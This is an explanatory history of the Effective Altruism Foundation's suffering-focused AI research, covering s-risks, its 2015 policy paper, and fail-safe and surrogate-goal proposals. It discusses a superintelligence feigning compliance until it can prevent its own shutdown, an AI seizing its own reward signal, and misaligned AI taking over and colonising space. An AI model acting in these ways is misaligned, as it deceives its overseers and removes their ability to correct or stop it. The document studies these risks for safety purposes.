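# The Effective Altruism Foundation's suffering-focused strategy for artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2020

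## The foundation, its vocabulary and its 2015 policy paper

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a German-Swiss charity that ran and funded projects to reduce suffering. It was part of effective altruism, a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most with a given amount of time or money. Between 2015 and 2020, EAF's researchers developed an unusual position on artificial intelligence. Discussion of the dangers of advanced AI centred on human extinction, but EAF's researchers thought that AI might also cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, and several of them came to see preventing this as more urgent.

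Most of this research came from the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which EAF ran as one of its projects. FRI is in a sense older than EAF. It dates from July 2013, according to *Center on Long-Term Risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, while EAF took over the activities and funds of its predecessor, GBS Switzerland, in November 2015. In March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), or CLR, and its older essays now appear under that name.

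FRI aimed to find out how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. In *Our Mission*, Gloor gave two reasons for concentrating on smarter-than-human AI. The first was that such a system could invent further technologies by itself, including the means to colonise space quickly. The second was that it would be far better than any human society at preserving itself and its goals, so whoever influenced those goals at the start might predictably affect the world for thousands or even millions of years.

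AI was at first one of several concerns for EAF as a whole. Its charter lists poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and "future technologies", and does not mention AI. EAF raised money for charities from professional poker players, launched Swiss ballot initiatives on behalf of animals through its project Sentience Politics, and started another initiative that led the city of Zurich to increase its development aid. In 2015, EAF and its predecessors spent 6.5 per cent of their total expenditure on FRI, slightly less than on the poker project.

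### Existential risk and s-risk

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views, some stricter than others, that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Gloor described FRI's own version as the view that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering, such as torture or severe depression. On this view, happiness and the fulfilment of people's life goals still had value, but they counted for less when they conflicted with preventing suffering.

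The researchers needed a new term for the outcomes they feared because "existential risk" did not fit. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Permanent stagnation under a worldwide tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe, as extinction is. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that this definition puts an empty future and a future full of torment in the same class, although many people would think the second far worse. They also noted that writers often used "existential risk" to mean only the risk of extinction, which ignored the quality of the future.

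Their alternative was the suffering risk, or s-risk, meaning a risk of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Althaus and Gloor illustrate how this differs from an existential risk with a future that holds 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. About 10^11 human beings have ever been born, so the event creates about a hundred trillion unhappy beings for each of them, which makes it an s-risk. It is not an existential risk, because intelligent life has survived and realised nearly all of its potential, with ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. It would count as one only in the weak sense that the future would have been better still had the 10^25 been happy too.

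The case depends on how one reads "potential". Someone who thinks a cosmic civilisation has failed if it contains severe suffering on this scale can say its potential was curtailed, which would make every s-risk an existential risk as well. Althaus and Gloor's distinction between the two holds on the more usual reading, where potential means how much a civilisation achieves overall. Conversely, an event that killed everyone and left a lifeless universe would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering.

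Misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could lead to human extinction, an s-risk, or both. A system that destroyed humanity and then filled space with machinery that felt nothing would cause extinction alone. If some of that machinery contained minds capable of suffering, the outcome would also be an s-risk.

The definition of s-risk has changed from a fixed threshold to a relative one. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) required the suffering to be severe, astronomical in scale and far greater than all the suffering in Earth's history so far. Althaus and Gloor used the same threshold in an earlier version of their essay. In the version they last edited in August 2019, the suffering must instead be "significant" compared with expected future suffering.

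Invented figures can illustrate the change in definition. Suppose all suffering on Earth so far amounts to one unit, and expected future suffering to a million units. An event that added a hundred units would vastly exceed all past suffering, so it would be an s-risk under the 2017 definition. But it would add only a ten-thousandth to the expected total, so it would hardly qualify under the later definition. The later definition could also include events that the 2017 definition excludes. If humanity is likely to stay on Earth and expected future suffering is small, an event could be large relative to that total and still fall short of the 2017 threshold, though it is doubtful that the word "cosmically" would then fit.

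Althaus and Gloor count only "action-relevant" suffering in the expected total, meaning suffering somebody could do something about. Without this restriction the definition might be useless, because the universe may contain vast amounts of suffering beyond anyone's influence, and every preventable catastrophe would look negligible by comparison.

The newer definition suits people who have to decide where to put their effort, since it picks out events that make up a notable share of the suffering they could hope to prevent. But it also makes the term depend on a forecast, so two people who agree about what an event would involve can disagree about whether it is an s-risk if one of them expects a much worse future. Even the case of the 10^25 unhappy beings becomes less certain, because anyone who already expected 10^30 unhappy beings would see the event as adding a hundred-thousandth to the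 total.

### The policy paper of 2015

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus and colleagues, 2015), EAF's paper for politicians and the public, refers to existential risk but does not use the term "s-risk". It appeared in German on 12 November 2015. Adriano Mannino, a philosopher, was EAF's co-president, and Althaus, Gloor and Jonathan Erhardt were on its research staff. The other two authors were Adrian Hutter, of the physics department at the University of Basel, and Thomas Metzinger, a professor of philosophy at Mainz. Eight professors, most of them in AI or computer science, endorsed the paper's main points. An English executive summary, *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks* (Effective Altruism Foundation, 2015), followed in December.

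The summary lists six proposed measures. The first two concern AI systems already in use, the third concerns the following decades, and the last three concern AI that might one day surpass humans in every respect.

1. Promote a factual and rational debate, so that people can set prejudices aside and concentrate on the most pressing questions of safety.
2. Adapt the law to the new technologies. Manufacturers should have to invest more in safety and reliability, and to respect principles such as predictability, transparency and resistance to manipulation.
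3. Examine whether existing social systems can cope with automation, and consider proposals such as an unconditional basic income or a negative income tax.
4. Fund research on the risks of AI development and how to prevent them, and give more public resources to the ethical side of technologies that will shape the future.
5. Encourage international research collaboration, on the model of CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics.
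6. Put research projects on AI systems that are likely to be able to suffer under the supervision of ethics commissions, like those that oversee animal experiments.

Much of this was ordinary technology policy. The full text gives the example of the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading algorithms interacted in ways nobody had foreseen and major American shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes, then recovered. Mannino and colleagues warn that a similar failure among military systems would be less likely to reverse itself. For the rules on manufacturers, they draw on four principles from Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People should be able to understand how an AI works and predict what it will do, early enough for the responsible experts to intervene. The AI should be hard to manipulate, and it should be clear who is responsible after an accident.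 On employment, they cite a 2013 analysis that found 47 per cent of jobs in the United States would very probably be open to automation within ten to twenty years.

The paper's long-term argument starts from a survey in which most of the leading AI experts thought that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century. The paper argues that a machine could have any goal, however intelligent it was, and that some humans' interest in ethics is no reason to assume a very intelligent machine would share it. Whatever its final goal, it would benefit from preserving itself and that goal, becoming more intelligent, learning more about the world and acquiring resources. A superintelligence whose goal gave no weight to the welfare of sentient beings would therefore cause death and suffering wherever that helped it. Switching it off might not be possible, since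 it would have reason to behave as its makers wished until it had found a way to prevent a shutdown. If the first attempt to give such a system ethical goals failed, there might not be another. The paper concludes that expensive precautions are worthwhile even if the probability of disaster is low.

They nevertheless reject a ban on all risky AI research, arguing that it would be impractical and that research would quickly move to countries with lower safety standards. Their proposal for a CERN-like collaboration addresses the same worry about competition between countries. They think economic and military incentives make a dangerous arms race almost certain, with developers giving up safety for speed and lower costs, and that cooperation between countries could counteract this.

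The argument against a ban is strongest where one country acts alone. If enough governments agreed on common limits, researchers would have fewer places to go, and the paper does not consider whether the coordination called for in its fifth measure could extend that far. It also does not explain how an AI laboratory modelled on CERN would work, including who would pay, which research would move there and what would happen to private companies. The summary makes the comparison with CERN in a few words, and the corresponding recommendation in the full text mentions only cooperation and coordination in general.

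The sixth measure, which concerns machines that might suffer, is the most distinctive. Mannino and colleagues adopt an account from Metzinger, on which a machine could suffer only if it were conscious and had a model of itself as a subject. It would also have to represent, within that model, that something was going against its preferences, and experience the model's content as simply real, with no way to step back from it. They report fairly broad agreement among experts that machines could in principle be conscious, at least in the case of neuromorphic computers, whose hardware has the same functional organisation as a brain, but much less agreement about other kinds of machine, including ordinary computers that simulate a brain. Given this uncertainty, they recommend caution in the summary. In the full text they go further and argue that researchers should avoid or delay creating artificial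 beings that can suffer, because such beings could come into existence in very large numbers and would at first have no rights and no political representation.

The German and English versions of this measure differ slightly. The German version covers projects on self-optimising, brain-like architectures that will very probably be able to suffer, while the English version refers to "certain AI systems" and mentions neuromorphic ones as the leading case. Under either version, the regulator would have to judge which systems are likely to suffer, and the paper says that experts disagree on this. It therefore asks for interdisciplinary research on machine consciousness.

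The full text of the policy paper has two main passages on the relation between suffering and extinction. The chapter on superintelligence states that a system whose goals do not match the preferences of all sentient beings becomes an existential threat and may cause more suffering than would ever have existed without it. For the claim about suffering, the chapter cites an essay on astronomical suffering by Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of FRI. The chapter on consciousness describes a worst case in which people create enormous numbers of conscious machines and treat them as disposable tools, with a historically unprecedented number of victims. According to the chapter, a small ethical mistake, such as classifying a type of conscious computer as unconscious, would be enough to cause this.

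The 2015 paper therefore already contained the idea of an s-risk, a year before Althaus and Gloor's essay. The paper did not say whether such an outcome was better or worse than extinction, and a reader who cared only about human survival could have supported its first five measures. The explicit ranking came from FRI in 2016, when Althaus and Gloor wrote that people with suffering-focused values should address s-risks before extinction risk. Metzinger later listed the 2015 paper among useful introductions to the literature in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*. EAF has since added a notice above the English summary that the paper is out of date and does not necessarily represent its current views.

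## Is astronomical suffering a greater concern than extinction?

When Althaus and Gloor ranked s-risks above extinction in 2016, they relied on a forecast that a civilisation spreading through space could well create suffering on a vast scale, and on a moral judgement that happiness elsewhere would not easily make up for it. Someone can share the forecast and still think that humanity's survival matters more.

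### How an indifferent AI could cause suffering

The route to astronomical suffering that these researchers discuss most begins with a superintelligent AI whose goals have nothing to do with suffering. The 2015 policy paper argued that such a system would seek resources whatever its goal. Althaus and Gloor therefore expect it to colonise space, where nearly all matter and energy lie. The number of minds could then become enormous. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of that many minds lived in misery, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

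An indifferent AI would create suffering minds wherever they were useful to it. Pain evolved to guide animals' behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do so, and an AI building robots or programs to work for it might give them something similar. Sotala and Gloor also cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions prompt specific responses, as fear prompts flight, while positive ones encourage play, which builds skills and resources for later. If an AI supplied its workers with everything they needed, it might therefore have little use for joy but still have a use for fear.

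An indifferent AI might also run simulations. It could re-run the evolution of life on Earth, including the suffering of wild animals, to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilisations. It could also simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study them and delete them. The amount of suffering would depend on which processes can suffer. If very simple algorithms can, the AI would create many sufferers without trying to. It would create fewer if suffering requires the kind of self-model that Metzinger describes.

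Some paths to astronomical suffering do not require a misaligned AI. Competition might favour anxious workers over contented ones, or people might fill enormous computer games with conscious characters created to be hurt. A superintelligence that cared about suffering could prevent most of this, but trying to build one is also dangerous. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said that some people at FRI thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction, but that this "depends on a lot of assumptions".

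### From suffering to priorities

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor (2018) considers where people should put their effort. He calls a value system downside-focused if in practice it mainly recommends making bad futures less likely, and upside-focused if it mainly recommends bringing about very good ones.

He then imagines that in 10 per cent of possible futures, "business as usual", life stays on Earth and continues indefinitely with today's poverty, disease and factory farms. In another 10 per cent, space colonisation produces astronomical suffering and little or no happiness. Gloor argues that lowering the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point would prevent vastly more suffering than turning every business-as-usual future into a paradise. With invented figures, if business as usual contains one unit of suffering and the astronomical case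 a million, creating paradise removes 0.1 expected units, while the one-point reduction removes 10,000.

This explains why a downside-focused person would work on s-risks before utopia, but putting s-risks before preventing extinction needs a further argument. If humans died out, they would not colonise space and could not cause suffering there. They also could not relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, but Gloor gives this little weight because the universe looks empty. He concludes that downside-focused people have more to lose than to gain from space colonisation.

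AI differs from other causes of extinction because an AI that killed everyone would probably colonise space for its own purposes, whereas a pandemic that killed everyone would leave nobody to do so. People who prioritise preventing extinction and people who prioritise preventing astronomical suffering could therefore both have reason to prevent an AI takeover. They disagree mainly about other causes of extinction, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war.

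### The exchange rate

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are possible futures. Whether a ticket is worth having depends on the buyer's normative exchange rate, which is the amount of happiness that makes up for one unit of suffering on a given moral view. Reducing extinction risk is good on that view only if the expected ratio of future happiness to future suffering exceeds this rate.

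If H is expected happiness, S expected suffering and r the exchange rate between them, the future is worth H − rS, which is positive when H/S is greater than r. Suppose H is 50 and S is 1. The future is then worth 40 if r is 10, which makes survival good, but −50 if r is 100, which makes survival bad. On the strictest views, no amount of happiness can make up for torture, so no ratio would be high enough. Gloor guesses that a view becomes downside-focused when it holds that reducing extreme suffering is 100 or perhaps 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness.

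The expected ratio of happiness to suffering is a poor guide to the typical future. If one future in a hundred contained 10,000 units of happiness and no suffering, and each of the others contained one unit of happiness and two of suffering, the expected ratio would be about 51 to 1, even though 99 futures in a hundred would contain more suffering than happiness. Althaus and Gloor suspect that the real distribution is somewhat like this. They accept that the expected ratio is above one, and plausibly well above it, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, but they think the median future is less likely to be positive.

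Gloor later estimated that a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than all the futures combined in which space is colonised but there is much less happiness. He based this figure on personal judgement rather than a model. His own instinct was about 100 times, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. He also thought futures of almost unrelieved misery were very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would also contain happiness.

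### The case for a good future

Classical utilitarians reject giving suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. For them, 10^20 happy lives are as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad, and an empty universe is an enormous waste. Sotala and Gloor appeal instead to the intuition that helping a million people in pain is more important than creating ten million happy ones, and to many people's feeling that no amount of enjoyment elsewhere can justify torture.

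A utilitarian can reply that nobody has experienced the greatest physically possible happiness, so intuitions about it are unreliable. Gloor offers some support for this reply. Selection pressure against animals maximising their own pleasure was stronger than against maximising their own pain, so the rarity of extreme bliss in humans may reflect our biology rather than a limit on happiness itself. He also reports the contrary view that creating happiness, however intense, would be less urgent than preventing agony, and better forecasts could not settle this disagreement.

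Sotala and Gloor also make the weaker, more defensible claim that nearly every value system gives some reason to prevent s-risks. A classical utilitarian might accept severe suffering for a minority in exchange for much more happiness, but would reject a history in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones. This makes s-risks a shared concern, but not necessarily a greater one than extinction.

Optimists can also argue that the future will contain far more happiness than suffering, because almost everyone prefers happiness, few people are sadists, and technology has improved many lives. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. If they were right, even a view that gives suffering 1,000 times the weight of happiness would favour survival. Althaus and Gloor answer that good intentions did not prevent factory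 farming, that people tend to avoid thinking about horrors, and that so extreme a ratio would need enormous amounts of evidence. The last point is a good reason to distrust the figure of a million, but it leaves open whether the right figure is 10 or 10,000, a difference that would decide the question for many views.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the optimists a more developed argument in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They argue that what future agents want for others might match what we would want after long reflection, or be unrelated to it, but is very unlikely, among all possible preferences, to be the exact opposite. Agents who try to affect the welfare of others would therefore, in their view, create far more happiness than misery. Minds designed for happiness would also produce more of it per unit of resources than minds whose feelings are a by-product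 of their work, so a little concern for others could outweigh a great deal of indifference. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that space colonisation has negative expected value only on relatively strongly suffering-focused views.

They are less sure when they extrapolate from the present. In their model of humans, farmed animals and wild animals spreading to other planets, total welfare is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons and negative if they weight it by the square root of that number.

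Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument from preferences gives a good reason to expect a high ratio of happiness to suffering. It gives less reason to expect little suffering, because goodwill mostly adds happy minds and may not remove the miserable ones that indifference creates. They acknowledge that some of the most discussed s-risks are side effects of such indifference. The amount of suffering still matters a great deal to someone who thinks it takes hundreds of units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering.

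### Are the bad scenarios too speculative?

Althaus and Gloor argue that these scenarios deserve attention even though they are speculative. They say that their prediction comes true if any one of many paths leads to vast suffering, and that people tend to underestimate such combined probabilities. If there are ten independent paths, each with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent.

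The calculation fails if the paths share a premise. Many of them require that computer programs can suffer. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that they can, and that if so, each of the ten paths has an even chance of occurring. Each path still has a probability of 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one is now just under 2 per cent, and adding more paths of the same kind cannot raise it above 2 per cent. Gloor thinks a credence of 5 per cent or less in digital sentience would be hard to justify, since most philosophers of mind believe it is possible. But other shared premises, such as that anybody will colonise space, also limit the total. And many unlikely paths to vast numbers of happy minds would add up in the same way.

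Althaus and Gloor concede that an indifferent AI might create happy workers as readily as miserable ones, but they give two reasons for still expecting the overall balance to be bad. First, anyone who gives suffering extra weight will be more likely to judge a mixture of happiness and suffering bad. Second, the things people value are complex, so chance should produce suffering more often than anything we would value highly.

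The first reason works only for people who already accept a high exchange rate. The second depends on a theory of value, because if simple pleasure is good in itself, a contented program counts in full and the asymmetry largely disappears. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that evolution may have made animals' pain more intense than their pleasure, but that this pressure would not apply to designed minds. Nobody knows what such minds would feel by default. This objection weakens the claim that an indifferent AI would produce more suffering than happiness, but it does not settle how much suffering there would be.

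### Could the survivors decide later?

Some effective altruists argue from option value that extinction risk should come first, even for someone who gives upside-focused views a probability of only 1 to 20 per cent. Extinction is final, whereas survivors would have time to study the question and could decline to colonise space if the suffering-focused side proved right.

Gloor objects that the option-value argument relies on the survivors being careful, modest and altruistic, but a future controlled by such people is already one of the safer ones. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return before compassionate people gain control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz largely agree, even though they defend work against extinction. They say the option has value only if future agents have better judgement than ours and enough coordination to stop any group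 from setting out on its own. In one of their models, where the value of the future ranges from about −0.9 to 0.9, the option is worth only 0.07. Gloor gives the option more weight for people who find upside-focused views reasonably likely, since our descendants may discover considerations nobody has thought of yet.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also question the assumption that extinction would leave space empty. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials might arrive, and their values would probably be further from ours. This should make pessimists more favourable to human survival, but how much more depends on how likely other colonisers are to replace humanity and how much suffering they would cause, both of which are unknown. If the chance of replacement were one in four, the other colonisers would have to cause more than four times as much suffering as humans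 for survival to be the better outcome for somebody concerned only with suffering.

It is also unclear how often a catastrophe would prevent colonisation. After talking to researchers who had studied the question, Gloor estimated an 80 to 93 per cent probability that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay it. He thought a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse, with harsher values or more dangerous arms races. Even so, he tentatively judged that preventing these catastrophes would increase expected suffering, because it would make colonisation more likely.

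Gloor's own estimates are closely balanced on whether preventing catastrophes would reduce expected suffering. If 80 per cent of catastrophes only delayed civilisation, preventing them would reduce expected suffering as long as the rebuilt civilisation would have caused over 25 per cent more suffering than ours. At 93 per cent, that threshold falls to about 8 per cent. Gloor stresses his uncertainty, and a small change in his view of recovery would reverse the conclusion.

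### Moral cooperation

People who prefer an empty universe to a risky one seem committed to welcoming extinction. Gloor admits that this implication is counterintuitive, and that many people would rather adopt a different morality than accept it. His main answer is moral cooperation, which means giving weight to the aims of people with other values so that all sides do better.

He illustrates this with a future in which most people flourish but some suffer because of a particular problem. One could prevent the suffering by preventing the whole future, which is acceptable under only a few strict views, or by solving the problem, which almost everybody would support. Gloor says downside-focused people should choose projects of the second kind and "should not increase extinction risks". He accepts that work against extinction can be part of a fair compromise. In return, he thinks people who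 support such work should put some effort into reducing s-risks.

People can oppose extinction without hoping for a cosmic civilisation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that even if creating happy people has no value, extinction would mean the premature deaths of the 7.6 billion people then alive. A suffering-focused group that worked towards extinction would be acting against the interests of almost everybody.

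Gloor sees cooperation as more than a bargain because he thinks morality includes duties to respect other people's goals as well as compassion. He cites Kantian ethics and work in decision theory on choosing as if for everyone who reasons in a similar way. He also appeals to moral uncertainty, since a person unsure about the value of happiness should not rely entirely on one answer. Someone who accepts these duties has a firmer reason not to endanger humanity than someone who cooperates only for the benefits, whose reason could disappear if circumstances changed. Both could still believe that an empty future contains less to regret, so the argument limits what suffering-focused people may do more than it changes what they prefer.

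### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, have recently paid more attention to how good it will be. In March 2025 the EA Forum held an *Existential Choices Debate Week* on whether additional effort should go into reducing the chance of extinction or into improving the futures in which we survive. That August, the philosopher William MacAskill argued for the latter in a series of essays, *Better Futures* (2025).

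The opening essay, *Introducing Better Futures*, multiplies the probability of survival by the value of the future if we survive. Suppose the probability of survival is 80 per cent, and the future would then achieve 10 per cent of its possible value. The product is 8 per cent. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

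These figures concern lost happiness more than suffering, because the surviving future still has positive value. If its value were −10 per cent, guaranteeing survival would lower the product from −8 to −10 per cent. FRI's researchers were worried about this case.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi later argued in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) against making existential risk the sole priority. They reject the picture they say would justify that policy, in which likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the accompanying forum post, replied that most lasting changes for the worse would leave the world with less than a tenth of its possible value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. If so, the dispute is partly about what "existential" means, as was Althaus and Gloor's objection to Bostrom's definition.

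Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, describes a shift among longtermists from extinction towards other dangers, especially a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She thinks the shift is partly justified, because AI systems understand human intentions better than many people expected, and because progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to control the technology but perhaps too fast for governments to keep up. She also suspects that changing fashions and politics played a part. She notes that extinction is permanent, whereas most other effects of our actions fade with time.

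In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 per cent chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He estimated a more than 50 per cent chance of one that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation. Part of his reasoning was that an AI that disempowered humanity would still colonise space, as Gloor had argued in 2018.

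MacAskill also reported a survey of 16 people at a summit in February 2026, warning that the sample was tiny and probably skewed. The respondents ranked nine areas, placing AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second, biological risks fifth, and the wellbeing and rights of AI systems seventh. Astronomical suffering as such was not among the nine areas.

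## Fail-safe measures and the danger of near misses

People who want to prevent astronomical suffering can aim for less than a good future. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) proposed fail-safe measures, which would reduce the suffering that results if control of an AI fails. The report's original subtitle suggested that such measures "might be our top intervention", but Gloor later softened the wording to "In favor of".

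His premise is that avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than getting everything right. For a near-utopian outcome, the right people would have to build the first AI that outstrips all its competitors. They would need a satisfactory description of good values and a way to put them into a machine. They might also have to solve problems in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and guard against many failures that are hard to foresee. If there were four independent requirements, each with an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 6 per cent. Far more outcomes would count as success for someone who only has to rule out a few terrible ones.

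Fail-safe measures help when developers have some control over an AI, but not enough to get what they want. If they cannot influence its goals at all, they cannot make its failure milder either.

### Three kinds of bad outcome

Gloor sorts bad outcomes by how much control the makers had.

- **Controlled AI with bad goals.** The makers get exactly the AI they wanted. It might, for example, give everyone alive a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there, and some of the new owners might enjoy hurting others.
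- **Near misses.** The makers know the risks and try to give the AI good goals, but they make a mistake. The goals might describe human-like beings and the conditions in which they are supposed to thrive. If an error makes those conditions miserable, the AI fills as much of the universe as it can with miserable beings.
- **Uncontrolled AI.** The AI has goals its makers never intended, which probably have nothing to do with sentient beings. Suffering is then a side effect, for instance among the AI's robot workers.

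A near miss can be worse than no control at all because the AI may be trying to produce the minds that suffer. If an indifferent AI used 1 per cent of its resources on processes that suffer, and a near-miss AI used nearly all of its resources on them, the near-miss AI would cause almost a hundred times as much suffering.

### The proposals

Gloor suggests three ways to address the risk of AI that is controlled but has bad goals: promoting concern for unfamiliar minds, encouraging cooperation between value systems, and funding the AI project with the best values. He does not count these as fail-safe measures because control has not failed in this case.

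Gloor proposes guarding against near misses by first solving the problems for which a partial solution would be worst. Researchers would compare ways of giving an AI values, such as writing out a goal or describing how the AI should work the goal out. They would ask how bad the result would be if each method failed at its weakest point, and then develop the safest one. Gloor does not say which method that would be, and he leaves open whether corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it, would reduce astronomical suffering.

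For uncontrolled AI, Gloor recommends safety work on the designs that would fail worst. Ordinary safety researchers may abandon a design that looks too hard to control, but researchers concerned with suffering could still work on it, because they need only enough control to avoid the worst results. His candidates include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward signal, and AI modelled closely on the human brain, which might follow if scientists learned to emulate whole brains first. He warns that researchers must not speed up AI development, especially of the dangerous designs they are studying. This is a serious difficulty because a method for interrupting or directing a system may also make it more useful.

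The argument for this proposal depends on uncontrolled AI being worse on average than nearly controlled AI. The concern about near misses is that some of them are worse than no control. These claims can both be true if a few near misses are terrible and most are mild. Which proposal deserves more effort would then depend on how common the terrible ones are.

Gloor's other two proposals are meant to make the outcome less bad if control fails. An AI could have a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than its main one, which would take over if the main goal did not meet certain safety criteria. He admits that people with different values would have to agree on the criteria, and that the backup would have to take over in the right circumstances. Getting the backup to take over correctly looks harder than agreeing on the criteria, because the mechanism that detects a failure would have to work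 when other parts of the design had failed.

Dummy goals are for test systems that developers do not expect to become dangerous. A dummy goal would be easy to program, pose problems interesting enough for researchers to measure progress, and lead to a tolerable outcome if the system unexpectedly improved itself to superintelligence. Gloor thinks it would be difficult to persuade developers who take no safety precautions to use one. The proposal is also better suited to an AI whose goal someone can write down than to today's language models, whose behaviour developers shape through large amounts of text and further training.

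### Would an easily satisfied AI be worse?

Gloor's interest in reinforcement learning comes partly from a comparison between two kinds of uncontrolled AI. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Gloor argues that a "paperclip protector", whose only goal is to keep a single paperclip safe, might cause more suffering. Any resources the maximiser uses for research or simulations can't be turned into paperclips. The protector has almost no other use for its resources, so it could run enormous numbers of simulations to make its paperclip slightly safer. A reinforcement learner that seized control of its own reward signal would be in a similar position, because its reward would already be at the maximum and it could only make that reward safer.

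Suppose each AI controls 1,000 units of resources. The maximiser turns 990 into paperclips and uses 10 for research, defence and simulations, while the protector uses 600 for those purposes. If the same share of these activities involves suffering, the protector causes 60 times as much as the maximiser. But if the protector uses only 5 units and leaves the rest idle, it causes half as much.

The claim therefore depends on the protector using its spare resources, which it might not do. An AI whose goal is to guard something for billions of years should save energy, since any it uses now will be unavailable later. It might also avoid creating sophisticated minds that could become threats. Meanwhile, a maximiser that is still expanding would put most of its resources into machinery, because sending out a probe now lets it make more paperclips later.

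Gloor himself complicates the argument by adding that protectors may be easier to compromise with, and might agree to help maximisers in return for something that serves their own goals. Because protectors lack competing uses for their resources, they would also give up little by avoiding causing suffering, if anyone were in a position to bargain with them. The argument shows that modest goals do not make an AI safe, but it is too uncertain to determine which designs most need safety work.

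### Does alignment work reduce the risk?

Alignment work tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Gloor examined its effect on suffering in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. Successful alignment would prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause, because an AI that cared about suffering would run fewer or less detailed simulations and use less efficient robots to avoid it.

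An AI that narrowly misses human values could cause more suffering than one whose goals are far from them. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might create them in conditions that do not reliably make them happy. People might also settle on a definition of suffering too early and leave out simple digital minds they would later have come to care about. An AI with random goals would ignore those minds too, but it would have less reason to fill the universe with activity that resembles life.

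The dispute depends on how likely terrible near misses are and how much suffering they would cause. In a hypothetical example, alignment work lowers the probability of an indifferent AI by 11 percentage points. Ten of those points go to an AI that causes no suffering and one goes to a terrible near miss. If an indifferent AI causes one unit of suffering, the work reduces expected suffering only if the near miss causes less than 11 units. Gloor thinks most mistakes would cause about as much suffering as ordinary misalignment, so terrible near misses could be much rarer than one in 11. Nobody has measured their frequency or severity.

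In 2018 he judged that alignment work would be "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if people did it with little attention to the worst failures, and "strongly positive" if they took care to avoid them. He expected many researchers to take this care anyway, because cautious, layered designs make sense for any unfamiliar problem. But once the worst failures were very unlikely, he expected most researchers to turn to other problems, while people focused on suffering would still want to make those failures even less likely.

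Gloor thought early AI designs should not attempt to specify human values in full. He preferred corrigible systems, which would give people more time to notice mistakes, and suggested first building an AI with limited effects that could help stabilise the world and prevent arms races. Such a system's goals would not include a detailed account of human welfare, so they would contain less that a mistake could invert. The system would still need to remain correctable as it became more capable, and its owners could use it for cruel purposes.

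### Surrogate goals

Even an AI with exactly the right values is vulnerable to a rival that threatens the people it cares about. One proposed defence is a surrogate goal, a harmless goal added to an agent and meant to draw threats away from what it really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. The Center's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) presents it as a way to avoid the worst results of extortion and escalating conflict.

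Suppose an AI's makers give it a strong dislike of blue glass cubes exactly 17 centimetres wide, which matter to nobody. A rival demands 30 units of resources from the AI. The rival could threaten to torture simulated people, which would use 5 units of its own resources and do 200 units of harm by the AI's original values. Or it could threaten to make a cube, which would use 4.9 units. The AI takes both threats equally seriously and gives in to either one 60 per cent of the time.

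The rival's expected gain is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 from threatening people and 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 4.9 = 16.04 from threatening to make the cube, so it threatens to make the cube. The expected loss by the AI's original values falls from 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 200 = 98 to 18, because if the AI refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the only result is a glass cube.

The AI still has to give up resources as often as before, because a rival that gained less by threatening the cube would go back to threatening people.

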